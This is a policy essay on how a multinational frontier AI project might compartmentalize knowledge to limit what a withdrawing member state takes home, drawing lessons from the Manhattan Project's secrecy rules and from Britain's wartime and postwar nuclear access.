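# Compartmentalizing knowledge in a joint AI project to limit what departing members take

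## What a departing member could take from a joint AI project

A joint AI project is a development effort that several states fund and oversee together. Its advocates mostly want to share the cost of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and to stop any single state from controlling it. If a state leaves or is expelled, its staff may take what they have learned to a competing national programme. Compartmentalization is meant to limit this risk by splitting the project's knowledge into parts and opening each part only to people whose work requires it. No joint frontier AI project has yet lost a member, so the evidence on what AI knowledge consists of comes from companies, and claims about departing states are inferences from that evidence.

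A departing member could take knowledge into its own national programme through copied files, returning staff, or project hardware on its territory. In a hypothetical project run by eight states, one member withdraws after three years, following an election, and sixty of its researchers and engineers return home within a month. Some of them wrote training software, others assembled data sets, and two attended the weekly meeting where the project's leads chose the settings for each large training run. One of the project's data centres is an hour from the departing state's capital, and local people work its night shift.

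### What there is to take

Training an AI model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, its weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of the leading training run of 2025 at about $480 million before salaries. A host state (a member with project sites on its territory) may not need to copy the weights, because it keeps those sites when it leaves, and a data centre that answers users' requests holds a working copy.

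The weights are a single object kept in a few known places, but the rest of what a member could take is scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes know-how on developers' hard drives, in documents and messages, and in the minds of researchers and executives. The most tangible part is the training code, which feeds data to the model, spreads the arithmetic over thousands of chips and updates the weights. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorize, so it too has to be taken as a copied file, perhaps on an unreturned laptop.

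To know what to run, a newcomer needs the recipe as well as the code. The recipe specifies which data to use and in what proportions, the model's architecture, the settings, and the training stages and their order. It is hard to protect because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it may be in the code, in internal documents and in the developers' memories. A thief can therefore copy it, read it or persuade a developer to reveal it, and locking the repository only prevents the copying. The most valuable ideas also tend not to be the longest to explain. For example, someone could learn the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most modern language models, from an overheard phone call.

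Most of a frontier model's training data is publicly available on the internet, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and the expensive part is the material that experts have labelled and annotated. A departing member could take this material and also training environments, which are simulated tasks, such as repairing a broken program, with an automatic grader that rewards the model when it succeeds. Data sets and environments are copied as files, usually large ones, so a monitoring system has some chance of noticing. But someone can remember the method for cleaning the data or the trick that makes a grader hard to fool. A member that contributed its own national data already has that data.

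Cluster engineering is the work of keeping a very large number of chips running on one job. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would each hold more than 100,000 AI chips. At that scale, parts fail constantly, and operators need to know how to lay out the network, spot a faulty chip before it spoils the run, and restart from a saved state without losing days. Some of this knowledge is in configuration files and maintenance logs, but much of it is known by the operations staff, who in most designs would live in the host state. If the host state leaves, it keeps both the machines and the people trained to run them. This is the only kind of knowledge for which the data centre's location almost completely determines who keeps it.

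Records of failed experiments are easy to overlook. A developer tries many ideas at small scale and drops most of them, and Abecassis and colleagues count rapid iteration on failed approaches among the ordinary costs of staying at the frontier. A state that knows which ideas failed can skip them. The full record is a set of logs, but the most useful part is often a single sentence ("we tried that twice and it made things worse"), which any team member could remember and take home unintentionally. How much money or time this knowledge would save is unknown, and the blueprint gives no figure.

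The last thing a departing member could take is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Restricting access to files does not stop people from taking this knowledge with them when they leave. The project can withhold it from a member only by keeping that member's people away from the work.

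The value of these things varies from state to state. Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone with the chips to run them. Know-how takes longer to put to use but stays useful through several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, provided they had chips, data and engineers. A departing member without these can sell what it knows or share it with a better-equipped ally.

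A joint project will tend to recruit members with resources that would help them build AI on their own. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the United States should bring allies into its project for their chip-making (the Netherlands and East Asia), research talent (Britain and Canada) and plentiful energy (Canada, France and Scandinavia). He also outlines a rival project that these allies could form without the United States, though he regards it as a poor second best for them. If they left the American project after some years, they would start that rival with much more knowledge.

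Real leaks so far have come from companies, by varied routes. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes two. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of system design, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. For the RAND study, twenty specialists rated the feasibility of various kinds of theft, and they judged human routes highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill, from amateurs to leading states. These ratings are expert opinion, not measured rates. They also concern theft, whereas a researcher who goes home after their government leaves a joint project does nothing illicit.

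### Need-to-know, clearance and compartments

Discussions of how to limit such losses use three terms from government secrecy that people often confuse. A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets. Belfield describes what it can involve at American government sites: questions about finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, limits on foreign travel, and often a requirement of citizenship. A clearance alone does not give access to secrets, because need-to-know is a further rule that a person sees only what their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A network engineer with the highest clearance, for example, should still not see the data mixture. A compartment is a body of knowledge open only to the people named on its access list, which a guard or a computer can check to enforce need-to-know.

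AI organisations already practise mild forms of compartmentalization. METR, which tests AI models for their developers, uses codenames for unreleased models. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it stands for, and they keep a log of slips and near-misses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an organisation might need far stricter arrangements against the most capable states, with isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They propose five levels of security and treat stricter compartmentalization as the main difference between the higher and lower levels.

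The purpose of dividing knowledge is to store each insight in fewer places and have fewer people know all of it. This suits a company that fears a bribed employee or a stolen laptop, because it limits what any one person can reveal.

To limit what a departing member can take, a joint project has to limit what all of that member's staff know together, and restricting what each person knows may not achieve this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project has ten compartments, admits each person to exactly one, and assigns people at random. A member with twenty staff will on average have somebody in 88 per cent of the compartments (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a member with five staff will have somebody in 41 per cent. Each person knows only a tenth of the project, but their government can have them pool what they know the week they return. These figures somewhat overstate what the member could take,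 because they assume that each person brings home everything in their compartment and that the pieces fit together without the colleagues who used to join them. But they also ignore integration points, the jobs in which someone combines several compartments and so sees them all at once, and a single national in such a job could be worth more to the departing member than the other nineteen.

Clearance helps even less with this second aim. Vetting is meant to identify people who might betray the government that employs them because of debt, blackmail or ideology. A returning researcher who answers questions from their own ministry is loyal to their government, so even a thorough background check would find nothing wrong. A multinational project also cannot restrict its staff to citizens of one country. It would have to rely to some degree on each member to vouch for its own people, who are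 the ones that might later bring knowledge home to it.

### What the main proposals provide

Four designs for a joint project are detailed enough to compare. The most concrete is the "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, and Intelsat was the international venture that built the first global satellite communications network. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of about thirty authors, several of them at Oxford, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", meaning capable states other than the United States and China. Belfield wants an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The oldest design, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy,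 Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a single world laboratory. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the most useful of the four on internal secrecy.

| Proposal | Where the computing stands | Who holds the weights | Secrecy among members | Terms for a state's exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Each founder holds an encrypted part | No rule; the security measures face outward | None |
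| Abecassis and colleagues | A few core sites, plus distributed computing | For the founders to decide | Members could share findings regularly | None |
| Belfield | The United States | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | US security agencies run vetting and site security | Allies may withdraw; no terms |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One neutral site, or a few coordinated laboratories | The laboratory | Compartments, and vetting before any sharing | None for states, though contracts bind scientists |

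MacAskill does plan for a defection, but only by the United States. Founders would hold the weights in encrypted parts, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. All founding governments would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill proposes both measures because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI existed. Putting half the computing in other countries makes sense against that danger, but it increases the risk from a smaller member leaving, because each new host government could keep the hardware and the crew. A kill switch may stop the hardware, but the operators would still have their knowledge.

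The same plan would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the know-how would then build up inside a firm, and a member state's share of it would depend on how many of its citizens the firm happened to hire and for which jobs. The draft treaty in the appendix gives the project ownership of all intellectual property, which would let it bring a claim against a former member but not get the knowledge back. The treaty has no clause on withdrawal, and neither do the footnotes, which appear in full in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note. The footnotes do include a variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own chips if it thinks the others are cheating. According to the footnotes, MacAskill has since grown more hesitant about the whole idea.

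The draft could still penalize a departing member. Countries that train large models without the project's permission lose their "good standing", and the others cut them out of AI-related trade. This rule would presumably apply to a former member that used its knowledge to train such models. The threat may not deter a state that had just acquired the means to build its own frontier models.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty with no provision for withdrawal generally does not permit it, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that left anyway would start its new programme during a legal dispute, with no agreed list of what it owed. The draft agreement against superintelligence in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has an article on orderly withdrawal,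 but that treaty would restrict research, so its members would have no joint laboratory to divide.

Abecassis and colleagues lean furthest towards openness. They want an agreement that protects what members bring in and provides for sharing what they develop together, including industrial secrets, which matter more than patents in this field because leading laboratories avoid publishing crucial details. A departing member would therefore leave with a full set of the findings. It might also take researchers with it. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to "call home" many of them to serve their homelands. People who came for that reason seem unlikely to stay if their homeland leaves. The blueprint allows for different grades of participation in view of national security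 risks, and a drafter could use that provision to justify restrictions, but Abecassis and colleagues do not.

Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States, with the American national security community in charge of physical, cyber and personnel security, so no departing ally would have a data centre on its territory. Staff returning home could still take knowledge with them, since British and Canadian talent is one of the reasons for having allies. Some disclosure is also unavoidable, because a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will take place, how long it will last, how much computing it will use and on which data sets. Belfield also considers sending finished weights to licensed bodies in each member state, under monitoring, and compares this to shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reactor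 uses up its fuel and an inspector can weigh what is left, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged. On departure, Belfield writes only that allies "could always withdraw participation", which he treats as a healthy check on American decisions.

Of the four proposals, only MAGIC would have its scientists work "on a compartmentalized basis". It would also monitor their private lives, bind them to secrecy under threat of prison, and forbid them to join similar projects after they leave. These duties fall on individuals, and it is hard to see who would enforce them once a scientist has returned home and the government there wants the knowledge. Two other suggestions from Hausenloy and colleagues come closer to addressing what a country's staff know collectively. One is to vet research before it reaches other researchers, including those from signatory countries, on the grounds that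 a method for getting the same capability out of a smaller model could make the largest models far more capable. The other is to let many states join the accompanying ban on outside development but admit few to the most advanced research, which limits a member's knowledge crudely, by keeping its people out. For members that are admitted, none of the four proposals limits how many compartments one country's nationals may cover between them, or assigns anyone to keep count.

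## How the Manhattan Project and its successors divided knowledge

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who commanded it from September 1942, decided which laboratories could exchange information, on which subjects, and through which people. At its peak the project employed about 160,000 people, and most of them did not know what they were making. It is only an analogy for a joint AI project, because a single government ran it and Groves was guarding against spies, whereas a joint project also has to plan for partners who may leave.

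### Groves's rules

Dividing up knowledge was official policy before Groves arrived. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the civilian committee in charge of uranium research had worked under "strict compartmentalization" since 1940. The Army turned this policy into detailed rules and extended them beyond research to almost everything else. The rules applied need-to-know to everyone, including members of Congress, and split staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

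The distance between the Manhattan Project's sites helped keep knowledge divided. Factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb, while other research went on in Chicago, Berkeley and New York. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission. Within a site, badges showed what people were allowed to know. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes red or blue badges for construction workers and junior engineers, and white ones for senior scientists who knew that the aim was a bomb.

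Groves put the terms in writing when two laboratories needed to share information. In June 1943 he met the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, and they agreed that the laboratories would exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement excluded whole subjects, including production reactors and the timetable, and named the people at each laboratory who could take part. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive matters. Any exchange outside the agreement needed permission from Groves or his district engineer.

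The Army treated its suppliers the same way. It split up factory blueprints so that no one person could infer much about the plant, required firms to make and assemble equipment in different places, and divided orders for raw materials among several sellers. When a firm's contract ended, security officers made sure it returned its classified papers or could protect them properly. This was the project's closest equivalent to a procedure for departing members, and it covered only written information.

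Very few people saw the whole project. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a profile of the historian Stanley Goldberg, puts the number at two, Groves and his secretary. That is probably too low, since Groves regularly briefed a committee of senior officials, and in 1944 the Secretary of War and two colleagues told seven leaders of Congress about the bomb to get its funding approved. But nobody outside Groves's office seems to have followed every part of the work in detail. In a memoir extract reproduced in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), Groves writes that the basic concept of his command was to keep authority and responsibility together. He was therefore the main person bringing the project's separate parts together, and one government had chosen him for that position. The members of a joint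 project would have to agree on whose citizen should hold such a post.

Groves thought that compartments also made people work faster, by keeping them on their own tasks. For some context, Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' contribution as crucial, but as one of many parts that had to come together. Someone building a factory can often work from a specification without knowing what the product is for, but it is much harder to do research that way.

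### The exception at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists with white badges heard how the project was going and discussed its main problems. Richard Feynman, who arrived just after finishing his doctorate, recalled the same openness in daily work. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he wrote that Robert Serber explained to the newcomers everything that theorists at Berkeley had worked out about the bomb. He also wrote that Hans Bethe, a senior theorist, wanted somebody to argue with and picked him because most of the other prominent people were away.

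Bomb design needed this because nobody could say in advance which facts each person would need. A bomb's behavior depends on neutrons, metals and explosives all at once, and the designers were guessing at much of it. R&D Today, summarizing a 2019 study by Thomas Gillier and Sylvain Lenfle, describes a process in which crude early experiments suggested theories, which led to changes in the experiments, until it was nearly impossible to tell which had come first. An access list that separated theorists from experimenters would have stopped this exchange.

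The laboratory's hardest moment came in the summer of 1944, when scientists found that their plan to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun would not work. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, recounts that Groves had by then committed more than $500 million to plutonium that might be useless. The only known alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and a small group studying it had made little progress. Within two weeks the laboratory had reorganized around implosion. Goldberg does not credit the colloquia, but the change was presumably easier for people who already knew what their colleagues were working on.

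Groves tolerated this openness because it stayed "inside the fence". Censors read the mail and guards checked passes, so the staff could talk freely to each other but hardly at all to outsiders. A joint AI project could hold similar colloquia and impose similar controls, but the controls would work only while the staff remained on site. If a member recalled its citizens, they would take home what they had learned at the colloquia.

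### What the compartments cost

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first pressed for an American bomb, made the best-known complaint about compartmentalization. He told a congressional committee after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Scientists, he said, had not realized that they could produce enough uranium-235, the explosive kind of uranium, for a weapon. The facts they needed to combine were in separate compartments, so they "did not put two and two together".

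According to Goldberg's chronology in *Big Science*, American physicists knew by the middle of 1940 that uranium-235 was the kind that split and that a chain reaction was possible. An expert committee did not report until October 1941 that a bomb was a virtual certainty, given enough effort. That was about sixteen months later, so Szilard's figure is a fair estimate of how long the work stalled. Secrecy explains only some of the delay. None of the six or seven methods for separating uranium had given a definite result, and senior advisers doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. The committee had reported twice earlier in 1941, but it had paid little attention to engineering and recommended only more research. It changed its answer after Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, added engineers and asked only whether a bomb could be built.

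One episode does support Szilard. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their reports to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, who locked them in his safe. His committee learned of them only that August, when the physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. This delayed the work by some months, though not eighteen, and it happened more than a year before Groves took charge.

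Szilard supported some secrecy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's 1945 official history, traces the first efforts to restrict publication on fission to a small group of foreign-born physicists around him. Szilard also said on another occasion that compartments did not work very well, because important matters gradually leaked through. If so, they delayed the work less than he told Congress, although facts that spread by gossip may arrive late or reach the wrong person.

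Other scientists made more general complaints. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded after the war that the Army had been right to be strict, but thought it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. Neither could quantify the loss, but a story of Feynman's gives a small indication of it. Before Los Alamos opened, his superior at Princeton sent him to every group in Chicago to learn about its problems. By his account, he suggested a method to one group that solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. Feynman often flattered himself in his stories and may have exaggerated the time saved, but his advantage was that he came from outside the group. The same tour also taught Feynman, then a junior researcher, how the bomb was expected to work, and he told his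 colleagues when he returned to Princeton.

The Navy's uranium work is a clearer case of lost time. At the Naval Research Laboratory, the physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, which uses the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one to draw the lighter atoms towards the heat. The Army's project kept the Navy at a distance. Groves knew about Abelson's work, but reviewers had turned the method down because it could not economically enrich uranium all the way to bomb grade. In April 1944, after a naval officer at Los Alamos had brought news of Abelson's progress, Oppenheimer pointed out that thermal diffusion could enrich the uranium slightly and the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge could do the rest, starting from better material. Groves had a thermal diffusion plant built at Oak Ridge within months, and later testified that overlooking the combination was among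 the things he most regretted. He had had access to the information for more than a year, but nobody who understood both processes had also had a reason to consider them together.

Secrecy nearly killed people at Oak Ridge. Workers there were purifying uranium-235 without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that amount. But as Feynman explains, water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a hundredth of that amount in solution could be enough to release lethal radiation. The danger came to light only because the plant kept getting its measurements wrong, and Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see why. The Army at first refused to let him. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution about, asked whether they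 meant to handle the purified material the same way, and learned that they did.

Oppenheimer sent Feynman to fix the problems. Feynman found large lots of boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall, apparently because nobody had considered the two rooms together. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would otherwise take no responsibility for the plant. The colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. The plant's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

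Records support the main points of this story. *Feynman and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) draws on research by the historian Peter Galison, who found that as little as 350 grams of half-enriched uranium in water would have been dangerous. Galison also found that Feynman corresponded with the Oak Ridge engineers until September 1945, so one lecture had not been enough. A weakness of need-to-know is that someone has to decide what each task requires, and the officers who decided for Oak Ridge did not know enough physics to see that its staff needed some. Fixing the problem also made Feynman a new integration point, since he had to walk through the entire plant and memorize where everything was.

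### Secrecy that changed with the work

The colonel's decision was part of a wider pattern. In *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a historical case study in *Organization Science*, Borpujari (2025) argues that what the project hid, and from whom, kept changing as the work advanced. At the start, nobody was sure which findings were worth hiding. When physicists who had fled to America proposed in 1939 to stop publishing on fission, their colleagues at first refused.

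As the project grew, its leaders had difficulty deciding where to draw the line between insiders and everyone else. They needed outsiders' help, so they told them that there was a secret and why it mattered. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, however, struggled to recruit good scientists because he could not explain the importance of the work until they had agreed to join, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Glenn Seaborg's Interview*.

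Later still, the worry was whether people who did not know the secret could do their jobs. *How covert innovation can work in practice*, Gustafsson's plain-language account of the study, describes the remedy as giving them enough technical background for the task while withholding the core knowledge. Oak Ridge fits this description, since its engineers learned how neutrons behave in water without becoming bomb designers. Borpujari calls such people "in-between groups".

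This study covers one successful project, so it cannot show how often such adjustments work or how often they reveal too much. It does suggest that access lists need constant revision. Groves could change a list in an afternoon. Members of a joint project who had negotiated the compartments among themselves would find that much harder, since every change would alter what some member could take with it when it left.

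### What leaked anyway

Army investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage during the war, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The most serious were on behalf of the Soviet Union, then an ally. In 1943, the Berkeley laboratory dismissed the employees under suspicion, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs under observation. After a similar case in Chicago, agents found secret papers in the luggage of a dismissed employee, a reserve officer by then posted to northern Canada. They confiscated the papers and had him transferred to the Pacific. A joint project could dismiss a member's citizen but could hardly draft or reassign them as the Army did.

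The most useful leaks came from Los Alamos, and the Army learned of them only after the war. Three men there passed information to the Soviet Union independently of one another, and what each could pass on depended largely on his job.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come over with the British mission, saw the most. He worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, another way of enriching uranium, and then in the theoretical division on the calculations for implosion. Groves's rules kept these two subjects apart, but Fuchs had a legitimate need to know about each in turn, and he still knew what he had learned in the first job when he moved to the second. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

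Theodore Hall, a Harvard prodigy, arrived at eighteen and joined a group that ran implosion tests. He saw less of the project than Fuchs did, but he knew the principle and how the tests were going, and in the autumn of 1944 he offered this knowledge to Soviet contacts in New York. David Greenglass, an army sergeant, was a machinist in a workshop that made moulds for the shaped explosives that squeezed the plutonium. He passed on sketches of the moulds and later a rough drawing of the bomb. He didn't know enough physics to explain why the parts had the shapes they did.

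Compartments therefore worked fairly well against the machinist but poorly against the theorist. Los Alamos had deliberately removed many of the barriers for its scientists because the project had decided it could not do its work with them, so this does not show that stricter compartments would have failed there. The Soviet Union also benefited from having several sources, because its scientists could check Fuchs's account of implosion against Hall's and notice a false or mistaken report. A departing member could compare its returning staff's accounts in the same way, with their full cooperation and no need for secret meetings.

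### Restricted Data

The wartime system depended on emergency powers and on most people's willingness to keep quiet until victory. Many of the scientists then went back to universities. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published Smyth's official history, which described the project's laboratories, factories and basic physics. The scientists could discuss what was in the book, but Groves warned in the foreword that disclosing more could bring severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

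Congress made atomic secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of the material they need, and the use of that material to generate power. An official has to classify most government secrets, but Restricted Data is secret by law from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government releases it. People therefore call it "born secret". The rule can apply to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal court barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had no clearance. The government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper had published similar material.

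Access to the most sensitive Restricted Data requires a Q clearance, which involves a thorough background investigation, and the holder must still show a need to know. The Act also changed how officials weighed a person's usefulness. In 1943 Groves had ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared despite his links to communists, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". At a hearing in 1954 Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the Act, because he read it as barring officials from considering how much the project needed someone. A joint project would have to choose between these standards, and it would probably need some of the people it trusted least, as Groves did in 1943.

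The Department of Energy, which now runs the American weapons laboratories, further divides weapon data into numbered "Sigma" categories. Someone with a Q clearance needs separate authorization for each of the sensitive ones. Sigma 15, for example, covers the design of systems that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and Sigma 20 covers crude or improvised bombs. Sigma 18 covers information that would significantly help an outsider copy a proven American design. Information belongs in Sigma 18 because of what a recipient could do with it, regardless of which part of the laboratories it came from. A joint AI project worried about a departing member could use the same test, because the way it divides work among teams may not match what a rival programme would most need.

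*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a handbook chapter for American officials who classify information, lists drawbacks of this kind of secrecy, including spending on salaries, investigations and storage, and bad decisions by people who were not allowed to see the relevant facts. It cites the British navy, which secretly chose an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913 and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. Punishing a leak can also require disclosing more information. The government had to declassify some Restricted Data to prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had passed on Greenglass's information.

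### What a project without a single sovereign could copy

An employer that controls its own buildings and computers could adopt many of these measures, but the rest depend on a state's power over its citizens.

| Measure | What it depends on | Use in a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sites, badges and access lists | Control of doors and computer accounts | Yes, although a host state could take over its own site |
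| Written limits on what two laboratories exchange | A superior whom both obey | Yes, if members accept one |
| Return of papers when a contract ends | Inspection before people leave | Yes for documents and files, but not for memory |
| Special categories such as Sigma 18 | Agreement on what would help a rival | Yes |
| Background investigations | National police and security records | Only with help from each member's agencies |
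| Reassigning suspects | Military authority over them | No |
| "Born secret" information, with prison for disclosure | National criminal law and courts | Only where a member has passed such a law and enforces it |

Members could promise in the founding treaty to pass equivalent laws, but a departing member could repeal its own or decline to prosecute people who had brought it information it wanted. Even between close allies, the state that held the offender decided the punishment. Fuchs had returned to Britain by the time investigators identified him, so a British court tried him in 1950 under British law and sentenced him to the maximum of fourteen years. He served nine years and, on his release in 1959, moved to East Germany, where he resumed work as a physicist.

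## What British scientists took home, compartment by compartment

Britain was a partner in the Manhattan Project. It helped start the American work, lost most of its access in early 1943, regained part of it that August, and lost nearly all of it after the war. It then built a bomb by itself and tested it in October 1952. American officials had let British scientists into some compartments and kept them out of others, so Britain's later progress in each field is the closest thing to a test of whether compartmentalizing knowledge slows a partner that leaves. However, it is a single case, and nobody designed it as an experiment.

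### The quarrel of 1943

The two countries exchanged results fairly freely until 1942, and at first Britain was ahead. In October 1941 President Roosevelt suggested running the work jointly. Churchill took two months to reply and then said only that he was considering it. In *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the wartime project, Lee (2022) counts this among Churchill's graver errors. By July 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". The Americans had overtaken the British and now had little reason to want a merger.

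James Conant, one of the directors of American war research, wanted to share much less. Restricted Data's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), a post on a history blog, reproduces his December 1942 letter to Vannevar Bush. Conant urged Bush to settle the terms before the full-scale project began, because the line between research and development was so unclear that it would be hard to exchange everything about the first and only some things about the second. That line would be even harder to draw in AI, where a large training run is both an experiment and the manufacture of a product.

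That same month, Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only what it could use during the war, even if this slowed the American work. Some of his officials suspected that the British wanted a commercial advantage after the war. The policy therefore had much the same purpose as compartmentalizing knowledge in a joint AI project.

A memorandum of early 1943 put the policy into practice by including the British and Canadians only where their help benefited the project. It denied them information on bomb design, the properties of plutonium, and the fast-neutron reactions that make a bomb explode. Fakley, a British defence official, writes in his short history *The British Mission* that the only real exchange left concerned heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor, and gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine membranes. Britain retaliated by withholding its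 own information and scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, complained that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

British officials looked into building a bomb alone. They estimated that a diffusion plant would take 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and up to £50 million, and concluded that the bomb would come too late to affect the war in Europe. The Americans lost out too, because by the time British experts on gaseous diffusion saw the American plans again, the contractors' schedules were too tight to allow the larger changes the British proposed.

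On 19 August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the British and American atomic projects. They gave two reasons in the preamble, printed in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The work might go faster if they pooled "all available British and American brains and resources", and it would be wasteful to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Each country promised not to pass information to third parties without the other's consent, and Britain left its post-war commercial use of atomic energy to the President's judgement.

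The agreement promised full and effective cooperation but made an exception for the design, construction and operation of large plants, according to the text published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. It left the exchange of information on these plants to "ad hoc arrangements", subject to a joint committee's approval, wherever they seemed necessary or desirable for finishing the project as early as possible. This applied need-to-know to a whole country, and the British had no claim to information about Hanford because the Americans could build it without them.

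### Where the British worked

Groves at first wanted the British at Los Alamos to work as a separate group on tasks assigned by James Chadwick, the physicist who led their mission. He soon gave this up, and the laboratory placed them individually in its existing groups. Fakley lists 19 of them at Los Alamos. About 35 more worked at Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. A party of sixteen went to New York in December 1943 to review the gaseous diffusion work, but most of them left the next month after offending their hosts by doubting the timetable. The rest had left by the autumn of 1944, and no British team went to Hanford.

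The mission was small, but six of its members headed joint groups at Los Alamos. William Penney, who had come as a specialist on waves, joined the group of five who made the laboratory's main technical decisions. James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, the shaped charges used for implosion, so the Americans could hardly have kept that idea from Britain. At Berkeley, Mark Oliphant ran the laboratory when its director was away, and his colleagues had complete access to the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge.

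Their access still had gaps. Anthony French, who was in a group studying the hydrogen bomb, later said he had nothing to do with the fission bomb at Los Alamos. The laboratory also kept all the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

Britain and Canada also ran a laboratory in Montreal, with several refugee scientists from France, to design reactors that used heavy water. The United States controlled the supply of heavy water, so Groves could set conditions. He let Montreal's staff have data from the research reactors near Chicago and at Oak Ridge, but nothing from Hanford's production reactors and no information about plutonium. But they also received a few used uranium rods from an American reactor, and a good chemist could extract some plutonium from these and study it directly.

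### The cut-off

At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both countries ended it. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement. Somebody misfiled the American copy among naval papers, and Roosevelt died in April 1945. By April 1946, President Truman was telling the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the United States had no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant. The Atomic Energy Act, whose secrecy rules also applied to allies, came into force in January 1947. British scientists still in the United States could no longer consult papers they had written days before, and the last British government employee left Los Alamos in April 1947.

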